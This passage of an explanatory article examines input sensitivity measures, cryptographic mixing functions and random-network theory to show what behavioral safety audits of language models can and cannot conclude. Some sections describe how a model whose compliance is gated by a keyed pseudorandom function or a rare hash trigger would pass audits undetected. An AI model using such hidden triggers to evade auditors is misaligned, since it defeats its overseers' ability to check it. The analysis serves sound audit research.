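# Input sensitivity of neural networks and what behavioral audits can conclude from it

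## What a behavioral audit assumes, and how input sensitivity is measured

A behavioral audit assesses an AI model from its inputs and outputs, without examining its internals. The auditor chooses some inputs, runs the model on them, records the outputs and draws a conclusion. Most safety tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are behavioral audits. AI companies publish the results before they release a model, and regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight, as Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

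Input sensitivity is how much a function's output changes when its input changes. It matters to auditors because their conclusions, such as "this model refuses to help with fraud," almost always cover inputs that nobody ran. A language model takes in a prompt, the text that a user or another program supplies, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> different prompts of just twenty tokens. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, contains 520. Even an auditor who runs a few thousand prompts tests only a minute fraction of those the model could receive.

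A behavioral audit tests a limited number of prompts, so any claim about other prompts depends on an assumption about how the model behaves on them. A single test is evidence about many similar prompts if small changes to a prompt rarely change the answer, but only about the tested prompt if any change can produce any answer. The test results do not show which case holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, notes that results on a finite test set do not establish the mechanism that produced them, so two models with identical scores may differ on every untested prompt. The survey still describes behavioral methods as essential, partly because they are quick and partly because an internal analysis often takes too many resources.

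### Bridges and programs

Before a new bridge opens, engineers in many countries drive loaded trucks onto it and measure how far it bends. The trucks weigh about as much as heavy ordinary traffic, far less than it would take to break the bridge. If the bending grows in proportion to the load, the engineers assume that it will keep doing so up to the loads the bridge was designed for. They do not test every possible arrangement of vehicles. Some tests have exposed faults by causing a collapse, and the US Transportation Research Board's circular *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* mentions cases in Serbia, Switzerland and France.

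The inference works because the response is continuous, so a slightly heavier truck bends the bridge slightly more. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study of how to establish that critical software is trustworthy, says this continuity lets engineers infer a great deal from a few sample points, and warns that limited testing of software rarely supports anything comparable. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, an article based on that study, the computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2009) wrote, "Software is not continuous." A passed test is therefore no evidence about an input that merely resembles the tested one.

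Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already argued that digital systems in general compute discontinuous mappings. They concluded that software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a physical part fails under too much of some identifiable stress. More weight makes a bridge more likely to fail, so a test with a heavy load also covers lighter loads. But a program that compares a date with a deadline gives one output for months and another from a certain second onward, and the change can't be predicted from the earlier outputs.

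Taken literally, Jackson's sentence is too strong. A program that averages a list of numbers is continuous, because a small change to one number changes the average only a little. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM* on a method for proving programs continuous, describes the assumption behind all testing as the hope that the gaps between sampled values carry little risk. That assumption can be supported by a proof for some programs but is false for others.

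A neural network has something in common with both the bridge and the program. It is software, but it computes a long chain of additions, multiplications and other functions of real numbers that mostly change gradually, so a small enough change in its numerical input makes only a small change in its output. Text, however, comes in whole tokens, and there is no word halfway between "legal" and "illegal". Every function on a set of separate inputs like this is continuous in the mathematical sense, so continuity no longer rules out large jumps in output between neighboring inputs. The auditor instead needs to measure how much, or how often, the output changes with each step in the input.

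### Sampled answers, average claims and worst-case claims

To measure such a quantity one must first fix what the output is, and with language models this takes some care. For each position in its answer the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the surrounding software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can thus yield a different answer each time. (Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes this randomness.) What does not vary from run to run is the elicitation probability of the prompt *c*,

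$$q(c) = \Pr[\text{an answer sampled for } c \text{ shows the behavior in question}],$$

and this is the function whose sensitivity an auditor would ideally know.

One answer per prompt is a poor estimate of the range of answers a model can give. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals. With one greedily decoded answer per request, Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3% of the requests harmfully and Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6%. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 17.9% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer from Olmo, and 74.0% did from Llama. An automatic judge scored the answers, and with that many samples, even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce many false hits. But if the judge errs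 about equally often on both models, its error rate cannot be much above two in 100,000, or more of Olmo's requests would have shown a hit. At that rate, false alarms would account for less than a quarter of the Llama requests that drew a hit, so most of Llama's increase appears to be real.

The claim also needs fixing. An average-case claim concerns inputs drawn from some distribution *D*, the mix of prompts that the auditor has in mind:

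$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[f(x) \text{ is bad}] \le \varepsilon.$$

A worst-case claim is that *f*(*x*) is not bad for any *x*, or, with sampled answers, that *q*(*c*) stays below some limit for every prompt *c*. In ordinary speech, "The model does not give instructions for making weapons" could be either a worst-case or an average-case claim.

An average-case claim does not depend on continuity. If a fraction *p* of the inputs in *D* were bad, the chance that *n* independent draws would all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the auditor needs only enough draws to make that chance small. Jackson's article, which is otherwise critical of testing, says that about 5,000 clean tests support a failure rate below one in a thousand at 99% confidence. (The formula alone gives about 4,600.) For a rate of 1% and a 5% chance of wrongly certifying the model, Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are needed, and a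 benchmark the size of AdvBench has more than enough. This works however erratic the function is, because a random sample estimates a proportion and does not predict the result for any particular untested input.

The number of prompts needed to tell a harm rate *p* from a rate half as large rises as 1/*p*. Kaur considers an auditor who can run at most 100,000 prompts. Once *p* falls below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a perfect score shifts the odds between the two hypotheses by less than a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that the evaluation distribution matches the deployment distribution, meaning that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. Kaur lists this as a separate requirement, along with a third, that passing reflects a general property of the model and not just something it learned about the test prompts.

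Finding no failures in a random sample provides almost no support for a worst-case claim. In a space of 10<sup>100</sup> inputs, there could still be one bad input or a billion. How much this matters depends on who uses the model and how often. Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries a day, and that a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million would occur about once a day over a million daily queries. The gap between audit results and failures in use widens further when users look for failures on purpose, because their prompts concentrate on the inputs that a random sample misses. To say anything about every input after testing only some, an auditor has to know something about how the function behaves from one input to the next.

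### The measures

Sensitivity is simplest to define for a Boolean function, which takes a string of *n* bits and returns one of two values. This is a drastic simplification of a language model, but the bits can stand for any features of a prompt and the two values for "refuses" and "complies". The textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) covers most of the standard measures of sensitivity.

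**Sensitivity at an input.** Write *x*<sup>⊕*i*</sup> for the string *x* with its *i*th bit flipped. The sensitivity of *f* at *x* is the number of single flips that change the output:

$$s(f,x) = \#\{\, i : f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}.$$

Sensitivity at an input ranges from 0 to *n*. It counts only single-bit flips that change the output, so it misses changes that require two or more flips. For example, a function might report whether 1s outnumber 0s in a string of 21 bits. Its sensitivity at a string with twelve 1s is 0, but flipping two of those 1s reverses the result.

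**Average and maximum sensitivity.** These summarize the local counts over all 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs:

$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x s(f,x), \qquad s(f) = \max_x s(f,x).$$

The average sensitivity can be tiny even when a few inputs are as sensitive as possible. It also weights all strings equally, and if the strings are prompts, nearly all of them are gibberish. The maximum sensitivity can be set by one input out of millions, and you can't tell from it whether that input is typical. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller description called the sensitivity profile, which gives the number of inputs at each sensitivity from 0 to *n*. Both the average and the maximum can be calculated from the profile, but nobody can tabulate it for a function of any realistic size.

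**Influence.** Here one fixes the position and varies the input. The influence of position *i* is the chance that flipping it changes the output on a uniformly random input:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f] = \Pr_x[f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i})].$$

If the bits are votes and *f* is the voting rule, the influence of position *i* is the chance that voter *i* decides the election. The influences of all positions add up to the average sensitivity, also called total influence, because summing over positions and averaging over inputs gives the same result in either order. Bun's lecture notes *Influence and Stability* (2022) describe this geometrically. The 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings are the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, and an edge joins any two that differ in one bit. The total influence divided by *n* is the fraction of edges whose two ends have different outputs. An auditor can therefore estimate total influence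 by repeatedly choosing a random input and a random position, and running the function before and after flipping that bit. The share of flips that change the output, multiplied by *n*, is the estimate. Influence does not measure the joint effect of several positions, so all the positions together may determine the output completely even when each has almost no influence alone.

**The Fourier expansion.** For this it is convenient to write bits and outputs as +1 and −1. The product of the bits in a set *S* of positions is then the parity of those positions: it is +1 if an even number of them are −1. O'Donnell shows that every Boolean function is a weighted sum of such parities, in exactly one way:

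$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i, \qquad \hat f(S) = \mathrm{E}_x\Big[f(x)\prod_{i\in S} x_i\Big].$$

The coefficient of *S* measures how well the parity of *S* agrees with the function. The majority vote of three bits, for instance, is ½*x*<sub>1</sub> + ½*x*<sub>2</sub> + ½*x*<sub>3</sub> − ½*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>. The degree of the function is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient, which is 3 for this majority vote.

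The squares of the coefficients always sum to 1, so one can treat them as shares and ask what share *W*<sup>*k*</sup> belongs to sets of size *k*. In the three-bit majority, three quarters belong to single bits and one quarter to the triple. The average sensitivity then turns out to be the average size of the sets, weighted by these shares:

$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \sum_{k} k\, W^k[f].$$

For the three-bit majority this gives ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Counting directly gives the same result, since the two unanimous inputs have sensitivity 0 and the other six have sensitivity 2, for an average of 12/8 = 1.5. A low average sensitivity therefore means that the function consists mostly of parities of few bits. The degree is a much cruder measure, because even a tiny weight on a large parity raises it to the size of that parity.

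**Noise stability.** All the measures so far rest on single flips. Noise stability disturbs every position at once. Draw *x* at random, and form *y* by keeping each bit with probability *ρ* and replacing it with a fresh random bit otherwise, so that each bit ends up flipped with probability *δ* = (1 − *ρ*)/2. Then

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho[f] = \mathrm{E}[f(x)f(y)] = \sum_k \rho^k\, W^k[f],$$

and the chance that the output survives the noise is ½ + ½ Stab<sub>*ρ*</sub>[*f*]. The factor *ρ*<sup>*k*</sup> shrinks quickly as *k* grows, which is why functions made of large parities are fragile. For very small *δ*, the chance that the output changes is close to *δ* times the average sensitivity. Noise stability is again an average over inputs, with the same blindness to rare ones, and the changes it measures are random. An opponent who selects the changes is a different matter. The average over inputs,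 at least, is avoidable: Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues (2015), in *Smooth Boolean functions are easy*, also define noise sensitivity at a single fixed input.

**The Lipschitz constant.** For functions of real numbers the usual measure is the largest ratio of output change to input change,

$$L = \sup_{x \ne y} \frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{d(x,y)},$$

where *d* is the distance between inputs. This is the quantity that the bridge engineer relies on, if only tacitly. Suppose that *L* is 2 millimeters per tonne and the bridge bends 30 millimeters under 40 tonnes. Under 41 tonnes it will bend between 28 and 32. Language models have a version of this as well, because they turn each token into a list of numbers before processing it and produce probabilities at the end. But the constant is a worst case over all lists of numbers, most of which correspond to no text, so it can be enormous for reasons that never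 matter in use.

The Lipschitz constant *L* fails for a different reason when outputs are yes or no. Suppose the outputs are written as 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is the number of bits that differ. Every non-constant function then has some single-bit flip that changes the output by 1, and no pair of inputs can produce a larger change per flip. *L* therefore equals 1 for all of these functions and cannot distinguish between them. Maximum sensitivity can be used instead to measure the smoothness of functions whose output can only switch between 0 and 1. Gopalan and colleagues describe it as "somewhat analogous to the Lipschitz constant".

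### Five functions on 21 bits

Small examples show most easily how much these measures can differ. Each function here takes a string of 21 bits, of which there are 2<sup>21</sup> = 2,097,152. PARITY returns whether the number of 1s is even, MAJORITY returns whether 1s outnumber 0s, and FIRST returns the first bit. The random function gives each string an output chosen once by coin toss and then kept fixed. The password function returns 1 on a single secret string and 0 on all others. In the last column, each bit flips independently with probability 5%.

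| Function | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Fourier degree | Chance that the output survives the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 21 | 21 | 21 | 55% |
| Random function | about 10.5 | 20 or 21, almost always | 21, almost always | about 67% |
| MAJORITY | 3.70 | 11 | 21 | 88% |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Password | 0.00002 | 21 | 21 | 99.99994% |

For PARITY every flip changes the output of every string, so all the sensitivity figures equal 21. Its 55% in the last column is close to the 50% of a pure guess, and most of it comes from the one time in three when the noise happens to leave all 21 bits alone. Each neighbor of a string disagrees with it half the time under the random function, which gives 21/2. (A cryptographic hash function aims at the behavior of this row.)

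The sensitivity of MAJORITY is concentrated in a minority of inputs. Kövér and colleagues give the exact counts for strings of odd length. At length 21, only strings with ten or eleven 1s have any sensitivity, and each of them has sensitivity 11. There are 705,432 such strings, about a third of the total, so the average sensitivity is 705,432 × 11 / 2,097,152 = 3.70. An auditor who knew this distribution could predict that problems would occur near a tie.

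The password function is the important row for audits. At the secret string, each of the 21 possible flips changes the output. At each of the 21 neighboring strings, only the flip that leads to the secret does. The other 2,097,130 strings have sensitivity 0, so the average sensitivity is 42/2<sup>21</sup>, or about 0.00002. This is about one fifty-thousandth of FIRST's average, and the password function is by far the smoothest in the table by both average sensitivity and noise stability. But its maximum sensitivity is 21, the same as PARITY's, while FIRST's is only 1.

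Average and maximum sensitivity can differ completely, so even a careful estimate of one doesn't tell an auditor the other. An auditor who tried 5,000 random strings on the password function would find the secret in about one audit in 400. Flipping a random bit of a random string would change the output for about one pair in a million. From the same data, the auditor could correctly conclude that the function almost never returns 1, since it does so for only one string in two million, but would be wrong to conclude that it never does.

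Even the correct conclusion holds only for the uniform distribution. Someone who knows the secret string may enter it every time. Low average sensitivity over one distribution of inputs is therefore weak evidence of low average sensitivity over another that gives the sensitive inputs more weight.

### Which changes count as small

So far, a step has meant one flipped bit. Kövér and colleagues remark that a binary code can represent any alphabet, so the theory extends in principle to text. But the choice of code affects the measurement. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 17 bits per token, and replacing one token with another may flip anywhere from one to all 17 of those bits, depending on an arbitrary numbering. Counting each changed token as one step is more natural, but that is also a choice, and it only loosely matches what auditors care about.

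Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in the prompt "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" changes perhaps one token and reverses what a correct answer should list. A model that gave the same answer to both prompts would be dangerous. The prompt "I went foraging this morning, can I put any of these in a soup?" shares almost no tokens with the original but calls for nearly the same answer. This paraphrase is much further from the original in tokens than the reversal is, even though it is closer in meaning. A good model's answers should change little when a prompt is paraphrased and should respond to changes in meaning, but a single number for sensitivity to token changes does not distinguish between the two.

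A model that is smooth along one kind of change may not be smooth along another. It may ignore misspellings and still respond differently to a polite version of the same request. Safety benchmarks usually include each request in only one form, which can hide this sensitivity. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request from SORRY-Bench, a collection of prompts that models should decline, and offered to help address discriminatory language instead. The refusal did not hold across variations of the prompt that tested the same safety property. A single case cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a model can refuse one wording of a request without refusing every wording. The National Research Council's study insisted that anyone who offers tests as evidence should explicitly justify how they bear on the property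 claimed. For a language model, much of that justification is explaining which changes the auditor regards as small and why the model should be smooth along those in particular.

Measuring sensitivity also requires a distance between outputs. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a query, with no intent to defeat the model's safeguards, can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that a rewrite raises this probability from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The difference is less than 0.001, so an auditor who used it as the distance would conclude that the model is almost insensitive to the rewrite, even though the probability rose a hundredfold. Someone who samples one answer to each version will very probably see two refusals, but over a million queries with each wording, the first produces about ten harmful answers and the second about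 a thousand.

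## Cryptographic mixing functions, where samples reveal nothing

Of the five functions on 21 bits, an auditor can learn the least from the random function, because none of its outputs carries any information about another. A truly random function is a table of coin tosses, and for inputs as long as a prompt, the table would be too large to store. But cryptographers have found short programs that behave like such a table. These mixing functions scramble the whole output whenever any part of the input changes, and they are the extreme case to compare neural networks against.

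### Confusion, diffusion and avalanche

In a classified 1945 report, Claude Shannon named two properties of a good cipher, confusion and diffusion. Confusion makes the relation between the secret key and the encrypted text too complicated to work out. Diffusion spreads the statistical patterns of the original message, such as how often each letter occurs, across so much of the encrypted text that they disappear from any short stretch. Designers usually get both by repeating a simple round many times. Each round replaces small groups of bits using lookup tables called S-boxes, then moves the bits around so that the next round mixes different groups. In 1973 Horst Feistel called the result an avalanche. One changed bit alters a few bits in the first round, each of those alters several more in the next, and eventually about half of the output bits change.

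Webster and Tavares (1986), in *On the Design of S-Boxes*, turned this picture into a stricter test. The avalanche effect is only an average, so it could hold for a function in which some output bits always change and others never do. Their strict avalanche criterion requires that flipping any input bit *i* flips each output bit *j* with probability one half:

$$\Pr_x[f_j(x) \ne f_j(x^{\oplus i})] = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

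Every input position then has influence ½ on each output bit, so each output bit has average sensitivity *n*/2, the same as a typical random Boolean function.

Whether a cipher meets the criterion depends heavily on its number of rounds. Webster and Tavares built a 64-bit cipher from S-boxes that each met the criterion. After three rounds, a flipped input bit changed a given output bit only one time in eight. When they wired the rounds together at random, the cipher needed about twelve rounds to meet the criterion. They estimated that DES, then the US encryption standard, needs six of its sixteen rounds.

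### One flipped bit in SHA-256

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, which turns a message of any length into a string of 256 bits. In the standard computer encoding, the characters "2" and "3" differ in a single bit (00110010 and 00110011). Their hashes, written with one hexadecimal digit for every four bits, are:

```
"2"  d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35
"3"  4e07408562bedb8b60ce05c1decfe3ad16b72230967de01f640b7e4729b49fce
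```

They differ in 130 of the 256 bits. Two strings of independent coin tosses would differ in 128 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.

To get there, the algorithm pads the message to 512 bits, cuts it into sixteen 32-bit words and stretches these to 64 words, one for each round. It also keeps a state of eight 32-bit words, *a* to *h*. *Relaxation of Strict Avalanche Criterion on All SHA-256 Sub-Function Combinations* (2026) sets out the round, which computes two sums:

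$$T_1 = h + \Sigma_1(e) + \mathrm{Ch}(e,f,g) + K_t + W_t, \qquad T_2 = \Sigma_0(a) + \mathrm{Maj}(a,b,c).$$

Here *W<sub>t</sub>* is the message word for that round and *K<sub>t</sub>* is a fixed constant. Each Σ combines three rotated copies of a word, so one changed bit becomes three. Ch uses each bit of *e* to choose between a bit of *f* and a bit of *g*, and Maj outputs the majority value of its input bits at each position. The new *a* is *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> and the new *e* is *d* + *T*<sub>1</sub>. The other words move along one place, *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and so on.

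For "2" and "3", the flipped bit is in the first message word, so it enters in round 1. After that round, 4 of the 256 state bits differ, one in *a* and three in *e*, where the addition carried into neighboring positions. The count rises to 32 after round 2 and 67 after round 3. By then the two newest words already differ in 20 and 15 of their 32 bits, about what chance would give. The total is still low only because the state still holds older words, some of them identical for both messages.

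In SHA-256, a bit in the sixteenth message word enters only in round 16, so complete mixing takes longer. Vaughn and Borowczak (2024), in *Strict Avalanche Criterion of SHA-256 and Sub-Function-Removed Variants*, flipped each of the 512 input bits in a million random blocks and recorded the state after every round. Until round 21, some flips still never changed a particular state bit, or always changed it. From round 23 on, for all 131,072 pairs of input bit and state bit, flipping the input bit changed the state bit at a rate within about a quarter of a percentage point of 50%.

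Vaughn and Borowczak nevertheless concluded that SHA-256 fails the strict criterion, because the most extreme rates differed significantly from 50%. That verdict was too harsh, because with so many estimates from a million trials each, the most extreme would be about 0.22 points away from 50% even for a perfect function, and theirs were 0.21 and 0.23 points away. The 2026 follow-up corrected for the number of comparisons and found that SHA-256 meets the criterion from round 23 to the last round, 64, except in rounds 54 to 57, which miss the threshold by 0.006 points. The paper suggests that some operations may dampen the mixing there. Chance seems a simpler explanation, since a word stays in the state for exactly four rounds, so a single unlucky estimate would show up in four consecutive rounds.

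### Pseudorandom functions and the auditor

The strict avalanche criterion compares only neighboring inputs. An observer could look for any other pattern, and a better standard would rule out all of them. Alan Turing described a small program on a Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers "to predict any replies to untried values" (quoted in Bogdanov and Rosen's survey, *Pseudorandom Functions*). *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) defined this challenge precisely.

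Their definition concerns a family of functions *F<sub>s</sub>*, one for each secret key *s* of *n* bits. Anyone who has the key can compute the function quickly. An observer without it may query any inputs, choosing each one in the light of the earlier answers, and then outputs 0 or 1. The family is pseudorandom if, for every efficient observer *D* and every polynomial *Q*,

$$\big|\Pr[D \text{ outputs } 1 \text{ given } F_s] - \Pr[D \text{ outputs } 1 \text{ given } R]\big| < \frac{1}{Q(n)}$$

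once *n* is large enough, where the key is random and *R* is a truly random function. "Efficient" means that the observer's running time, and so the number of queries, grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*.

Goldreich and colleagues also described a test that resembles an audit. The observer makes as many queries as time allows, then chooses an input it has not queried, called the "exam". It receives either the function's true output on the exam or a random string, with equal probability, and must tell which. They proved that a family of functions is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient observer does noticeably better than chance on this test. So however many outputs an efficient observer collects from such a function, they are of no practical use for predicting a new one.

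They also showed how to build such functions. The starting point is a generator *G* that stretches a random *n*-bit string into 2*n* bits that no efficient test can tell from random. Call the two halves of its output *G*<sub>0</sub> and *G*<sub>1</sub>. To evaluate the function, one begins with the key and reads the input bit by bit, keeping the left half for a 0 and the right half for a 1:

$$F_s(010) = G_0(G_1(G_0(s))).$$

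This amounts to walking down a binary tree whose leaves hold the outputs. The tree for a 100-bit input has 2<sup>100</sup> leaves, but a single evaluation takes only 100 steps down it. The proof replaces the strings in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time. If an observer could tell the original tree from a fully random one, they could tell apart two versions that differ by a single level, which would give a test that *G* fails.

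This guarantee depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, and that their existence would imply that P does not equal NP. The guarantee is also only computational, because a number of random samples proportional to the key length contains enough information to determine the function almost everywhere. With a 128-bit key and 128-bit outputs, two or three answers would almost certainly leave only one key that fits, but finding that key is infeasible. The key must also stay secret. SHA-256 on its own has no key, so anyone who recognizes it can predict any output by running it.

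Suppose a model complied with a request whenever the first bit of *F<sub>s</sub>*(prompt) was 1 and refused otherwise. After running a billion prompts, an auditor without the key could still predict the response to a new prompt no better than chance, even if it differed from a tested prompt by one comma. The auditor could conclude only that the model complies about half the time. If the model complied only when the first twenty bits were all 0, it would do so on about one prompt in a million. Several million random prompts would turn up a few of these, but they would not help the auditor find the rest, because they would share no pattern that an efficient search could detect.

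### Why looking random is not enough

A function can meet the strict avalanche criterion perfectly and still be easy to predict. Take 100 input bits, multiply them in pairs, and report whether the sum of the products is odd:

$$f(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + \dots + x_{99}x_{100} \pmod 2.$$

Flipping *x*<sub>1</sub> changes the output exactly when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1, which is true for half of all inputs. Flipping any of the other bits also changes the output for half of all inputs, so the average sensitivity is 50, the same as for a random function. But a general sum of this type, with products of at most two bits, has only 5,051 coefficients. Someone who guessed that the function had this form could find the coefficients by solving linear equations from slightly more than 5,051 random samples, and could then predict the output on all 2<sup>100</sup> inputs.

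Shortened versions of SHA-256 have the same weakness, though it is less obvious. The mixing looks complete by round 23, but Vaughn and Borowczak cite work that found collisions (pairs of different inputs with the same hash) in a 31-round version. Finding a collision in a random function with 256-bit outputs would take about 2<sup>128</sup> evaluations.

Neural networks can serve as observers too. Goncharov (2019), in *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*, gave small networks a hash and trained them to produce a message with that hash. This is inversion, which differs from predicting the hash of a new message, but it does test whether training can find structure in the function. Ordinary training needs a measure of error that changes gradually, so Goncharov let each bit take any value between 0 and 1 and replaced the logical operations with smooth versions.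 The results for SHA-256, on 1,024 random test messages, were:

| Rounds | Message length in bits | Average wrong hash bits, network | Average wrong hash bits, random message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 6.1 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 40.8 | 64.1 |
| 4 | 128 | 110.0 | 128.1 |

Chance gives only 32 wrong bits after one round because only two of the eight state words depend on the message by then. The networks made about four fifths fewer errors than chance at one round and a seventh fewer at four. Part of this decline is because the messages grew longer as rounds were added. With five rounds of SHA-1, an older hash function, the networks averaged 33 wrong bits on 32-bit messages and 65 on 160-bit ones, against 80 by chance. The smoothing also pushes every value toward ½ after many rounds, which leaves nothing to learn from. But addition was the main obstacle for these networks. When Goncharov removed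 the carries from two rounds of SHA-1, the average number of wrong bits fell from 13 to zero.

Pseudorandom number generators are an easier target, because most of them were never meant to be secure. A linear congruential generator produces each number from the one before:

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m.$$

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to continue such sequences. With the modulus *m* fixed at 2<sup>32</sup>, a two-layer network trained on 1,024 multipliers and 1,024 increments reached 100% accuracy on sequences whose *a* and *c* were not in its training data. A six-layer network trained on 32,768 different moduli could also predict sequences with new moduli up to about 2<sup>16</sup>, though here the researchers counted 60% accuracy as success. The length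 of sequence that a network needed as input grew only as about the fourth root of the modulus.

Tao and colleagues also worked out how the networks did it. When *m* is a power of two, the lowest bit of the numbers repeats every two steps, the next every four, and the one after that every eight. Without being given the rule, the networks learned to look back a power of two places, copy the low bits from there, and use the same spacing to work out the higher ones.

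Permuted congruential generators run the same recurrence but shift, rotate, combine and cut the bits before outputting each number, to hide these short cycles. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks on these generators with moduli up to 2<sup>22</sup>. The largest case took about 5.4 billion training tokens and a 52-million-parameter network. For modulus *m*, accuracy on new sequences passed 90% after about ½√*m* numbers, or 1,024 at the largest modulus, where a random guess is right once in 2,048 tries. From 2<sup>20</sup> upward, training failed within the compute budget unless they started from a network trained on a smaller modulus and mixed in some data from that modulus. Cutting the output to a single bit did not prevent prediction. For a plain linear generator with modulus 2<sup>16</sup>, a network that saw only the top bit of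 each number was right 95% of the time by the 256th number.

These generators were small, however. Tao and Barkeshli note that linear generators need around 88 bits of internal state to pass BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, so the 32-bit ones that the networks learned to predict would have failed it. The default generator in NumPy, a common Python library, is a permuted one with 128 bits. If the square-root rule held at that size, a network would have to see about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> numbers before it could predict the next. The experiments therefore show that a network can discover rules that nobody described to it, but they give no evidence that it could do so against a full-strength hash.

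### Whether a network can compute, learn or reveal such a function

A network can compute a mixing function because weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps are enough to implement logic. For bits *x* and *y*, NOT *x* is 1 − *x*, and *x* AND *y* is max(0, *x* + *y* − 1). SHA-256 on a single block takes on the order of 100,000 logical operations in a fixed order, so an engineer could write down the weights of a network that computes it exactly. An untrained deep network with large enough random weights can also map nearly identical inputs to outputs that are far apart.

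Training is unlikely to find such a function from examples. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that any learner that could predict a pseudorandom function on new inputs could also distinguish it from a random one. Training is an efficient computation on input–output pairs, so if pseudorandom functions exist, it cannot learn to predict them with any feasible amount of data or network size. Even PARITY, which is far simpler, is hard for ordinary training to find. The barrier applies only to learning from inputs and final outputs. A developer could instead train the network on the intermediate results of every round, which would give it a long series of easy tasks, or set the weights by hand.

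An outsider's chance of noticing the mixing depends on how much of the model's behavior it controls. If it controls every answer, detection is easy. An auditor can flip one bit in each of twenty random inputs, and if each flip has an even chance of changing a yes-or-no answer, the odds of seeing no change are about one in a million. The auditor still couldn't predict the model's answers, but would know not to extend the test results to other inputs. If the mixing decides only whether a rare condition is met, as in a trigger based on a hash, nearly every flip leaves the answer unchanged, and the model looks as smooth as the password function.

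## Random networks: smooth and chaotic phases

Before training, software randomly sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit acts on the units after it. The untrained network already computes some function of its input, and training starts from that function. If the random weights are small, the function is nearly constant. With large weights and enough layers, some networks behave almost like a hash.

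The mathematics is simplest for a feedforward network, whose units form layers, each taking its input only from the layer before. Layer *l* computes

$$h^l = W^l \phi(h^{l-1}) + b^l,$$

where *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of constants called biases, and *φ* is the activation function, which acts on each unit separately. One common choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Another is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance *σ<sub>w</sub>*²/*N*, where *N* is the number of units in the previous layer, and each bias from one with variance *σ<sub>b</sub>*². Dividing by *N* keeps the sums from growing with the width of the layer, so *σ<sub>w</sub>* measures the weight scale in a way that does not depend on width.

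### The correlation map

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what happens to two inputs as they pass through a wide network of this kind. For a single input, the value of each unit is a sum of many terms with independent random weights, so the values across a layer follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Their variance *q* depends only on the variance one layer earlier:

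$$q^l = \sigma_w^2\, \mathrm{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where *z* is a standard Gaussian variable. In tanh networks *q* settles at a fixed value *q*\*, often within four layers.

A second input passes through the same weights, so its values are correlated with those of the first. The same argument gives their covariance, and dividing by *q*\* gives the correlation *c*:

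$$c^l = \frac{1}{q^*}\Big(\sigma_w^2\, \mathrm{E}[\phi(u_1)\phi(u_2)] + \sigma_b^2\Big).$$

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are Gaussian variables with variance *q*\* and correlation *c*<sup>*l*−1</sup>. The biases raise the correlation because they are the same for both inputs, while the nonlinearity of the activation function lowers it.

Identical inputs stay identical, so a correlation of 1 always maps to 1. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map at that point,

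$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\, \mathrm{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big].$$

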